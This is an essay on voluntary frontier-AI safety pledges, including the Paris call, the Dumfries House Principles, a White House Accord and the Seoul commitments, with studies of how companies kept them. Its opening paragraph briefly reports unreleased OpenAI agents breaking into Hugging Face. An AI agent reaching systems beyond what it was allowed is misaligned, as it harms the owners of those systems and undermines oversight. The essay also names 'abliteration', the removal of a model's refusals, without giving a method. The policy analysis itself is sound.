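Developers of frontier models promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promise to have a way to shut down operations within their control, including during training and internal use. That promise would have covered the unreleased OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

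All signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold test protocols and stress test results. This comes closer to shared safety testing than anything in the Accord, because a developer could reuse a rival's method and outsiders could compare results.

The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company can therefore sign and keep its current evaluator, or argue that evaluation isn't appropriate yet if it has none. Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this has force only where such standards exist, and the American government's testing is voluntary.

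The wording also accommodates open-weight developers. Mistral can promise to shut down what it controls without promising to recall copies that others have downloaded. Developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", editing a model to remove its tendency to refuse requests, but they don't promise any particular remedy.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. xAI is on neither list. It is unclear why Google, Meta and xAI stayed out. Meta has little to object to in the text on open weights, and Google already submits models to government testers.

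### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III brought technology executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises private policy discussions, then ran confidential talks, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch at Buckingham Palace.

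Head Topics' *King Charles and Tech Giants Set Out 10 Human-Centred AI Principles* (2026) describes several of the ten principles: AI is an engine of human progress; prudence at the frontier is common sense; systems should be safe, honest and transparent by design; and people should keep responsibility for the highest-stakes decisions. The principles are voluntary, and their drafters did not intend them as a system of regulation.

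They touch on two subjects that the Frontier Model Forum has not addressed, liability and pace. On liability, The National quotes the line that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". They touch on pace at least in the reference to prudence. At the launch, George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, spoke of a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress".

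The companies could accept this language because it settles very little. "Proportionate" does not specify how much a developer should pay or for what. OpenAI can endorse shared responsibility while fighting California's lawsuit over its agents.

### Whether wider pledges ask for less

| | White House Accord | Paris call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Six signed | Ten signed, or nine on the Dutch list | At least six took part; no list of signatories reported |
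| American frontier developers | All five | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Testing | Each company monitors its own models | Common methods, published findings, and outside evaluation "where appropriate" | No specific duty reported |
| Who checks | An internal team, an auditor the company chooses, and a board committee | Independent evaluators, and national authorities that have standards | Nobody named |
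| What follows a breach | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |

If a coalition agrees only on what every member will accept, a pledge with wider participation should require less. The Dumfries principles are consistent with this, since they involved people from many sectors besides AI and require the least.

Broader pledges don't always ask for less. More companies signed the Paris call than the Accord, yet it asks for more on publishing results, shutting down models and reporting incidents. The Accord is firmer on only one important point, outside assessment, which each signatory promises without the qualifier "where appropriate".

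The number of companies that signed is misleading. Synthesia makes video avatars, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, so promises about frontier models require almost nothing of them. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only American frontier developers that signed in Paris, and both were bringing in outside evaluators that autumn anyway. The Accord had to suit all five frontier developers and Nvidia, whose chief executive opposed new regulation.

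The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an older pledge, are a bigger exception. Sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Neither the Accord nor the Paris call requires as much, although the Paris text cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork.

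Each company that signed the Seoul pledge chose its own thresholds, and nobody could punish a breach. A large group can agree to strong wording on these terms because members who dislike a duty can sign and then do little about it. What the companies do afterwards may then reflect the least willing members, so their record on earlier pledges is important.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

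In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find faults, to protect model weights from theft, and to publish reports on the abilities and limits of major new models. Nine more companies joined, the last being Apple in July 2024.

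Among other promises, the companies agreed to create or join a forum for shared safety standards, and five days later four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

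These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would score zero, and secrecy is easiest to justify when the subject is security. Several signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were not frontier developers, so some of the commitments mattered less for them. The study is therefore better evidence that the public couldn't check the promises than that companies broke them. The public's inability to check is still a serious failing, because the pledge had no other enforcement.

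### The Seoul commitments and what happened next

The Seoul signatories were each to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one. Mistral, which has now signed the Paris call, had not. xAI published a draft before the summit, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and released it in August.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 per cent. The study comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that wants stricter risk management and that Canada lists as a supporter of the Paris call. The criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul,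 so a low score doesn't prove a breach.

One of its findings does bear directly on the promise, however. The companies generally failed to say at what level of capability they would pause development. If a framework doesn't specify that level, nobody can show that the company exceeded it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation for it weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them. The parliamentarians could cite written commitments, but no one had the authority to rule on whether Google had broken them.

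The Future of Life Institute's review found that the frameworks still had similar gaps in the summer of 2026. The larger change has come from a California law, SB 53, which made part of the Seoul promise a legal duty, including for companies that had never signed it.

### The argument over voluntary pledges

Supporters of pledges can point to SB 53, which was easier for developers to accept because several of them already published safety frameworks. The Accord's signatories also agree that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A public promise can have some legal weight even before any such law passes, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. A company that promised an outside audit and never had one would be easier to pursue than one that had promised nothing.

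President Biden followed the 2023 commitments with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Five of the Accord's six signatories, all but xAI, had already promised outside testing in the 2023 commitments, and three years later they promised outside assessment again in the Accord.

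Critics fear that pledges replace rules. The Accord came only weeks after the draft executive order for an industry regulator had stalled. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force. But Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing". It also describes a new federal task force that is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be early February 2027.

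The Paris call drew similar objections. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that he had nothing against the text but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards had failed before. Governments may also be poorly placed to enforce the pledge. Canada signed alongside Cohere, in which it had just announced a $1.6 billion investment, so strict enforcement could reduce the value of its stake.

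It is hard to prove that a pledge prevented a law, since the law might have failed anyway. The proposal for an industry regulator had already stalled before the Accord, but the Accord probably made it easier for the White House to take no further action.

The Seoul record suggests that a specific promise with a deadline is more useful than a general one. The deadline produced 12 frameworks that outsiders could read, compare and criticise, even though eight companies missed it. The Accord's signatories have since agreed to a deadline for hiring auditors, but the Accord doesn't require them to publish the auditors' findings. Outsiders may therefore be able to confirm that the audits took place without learning the results.
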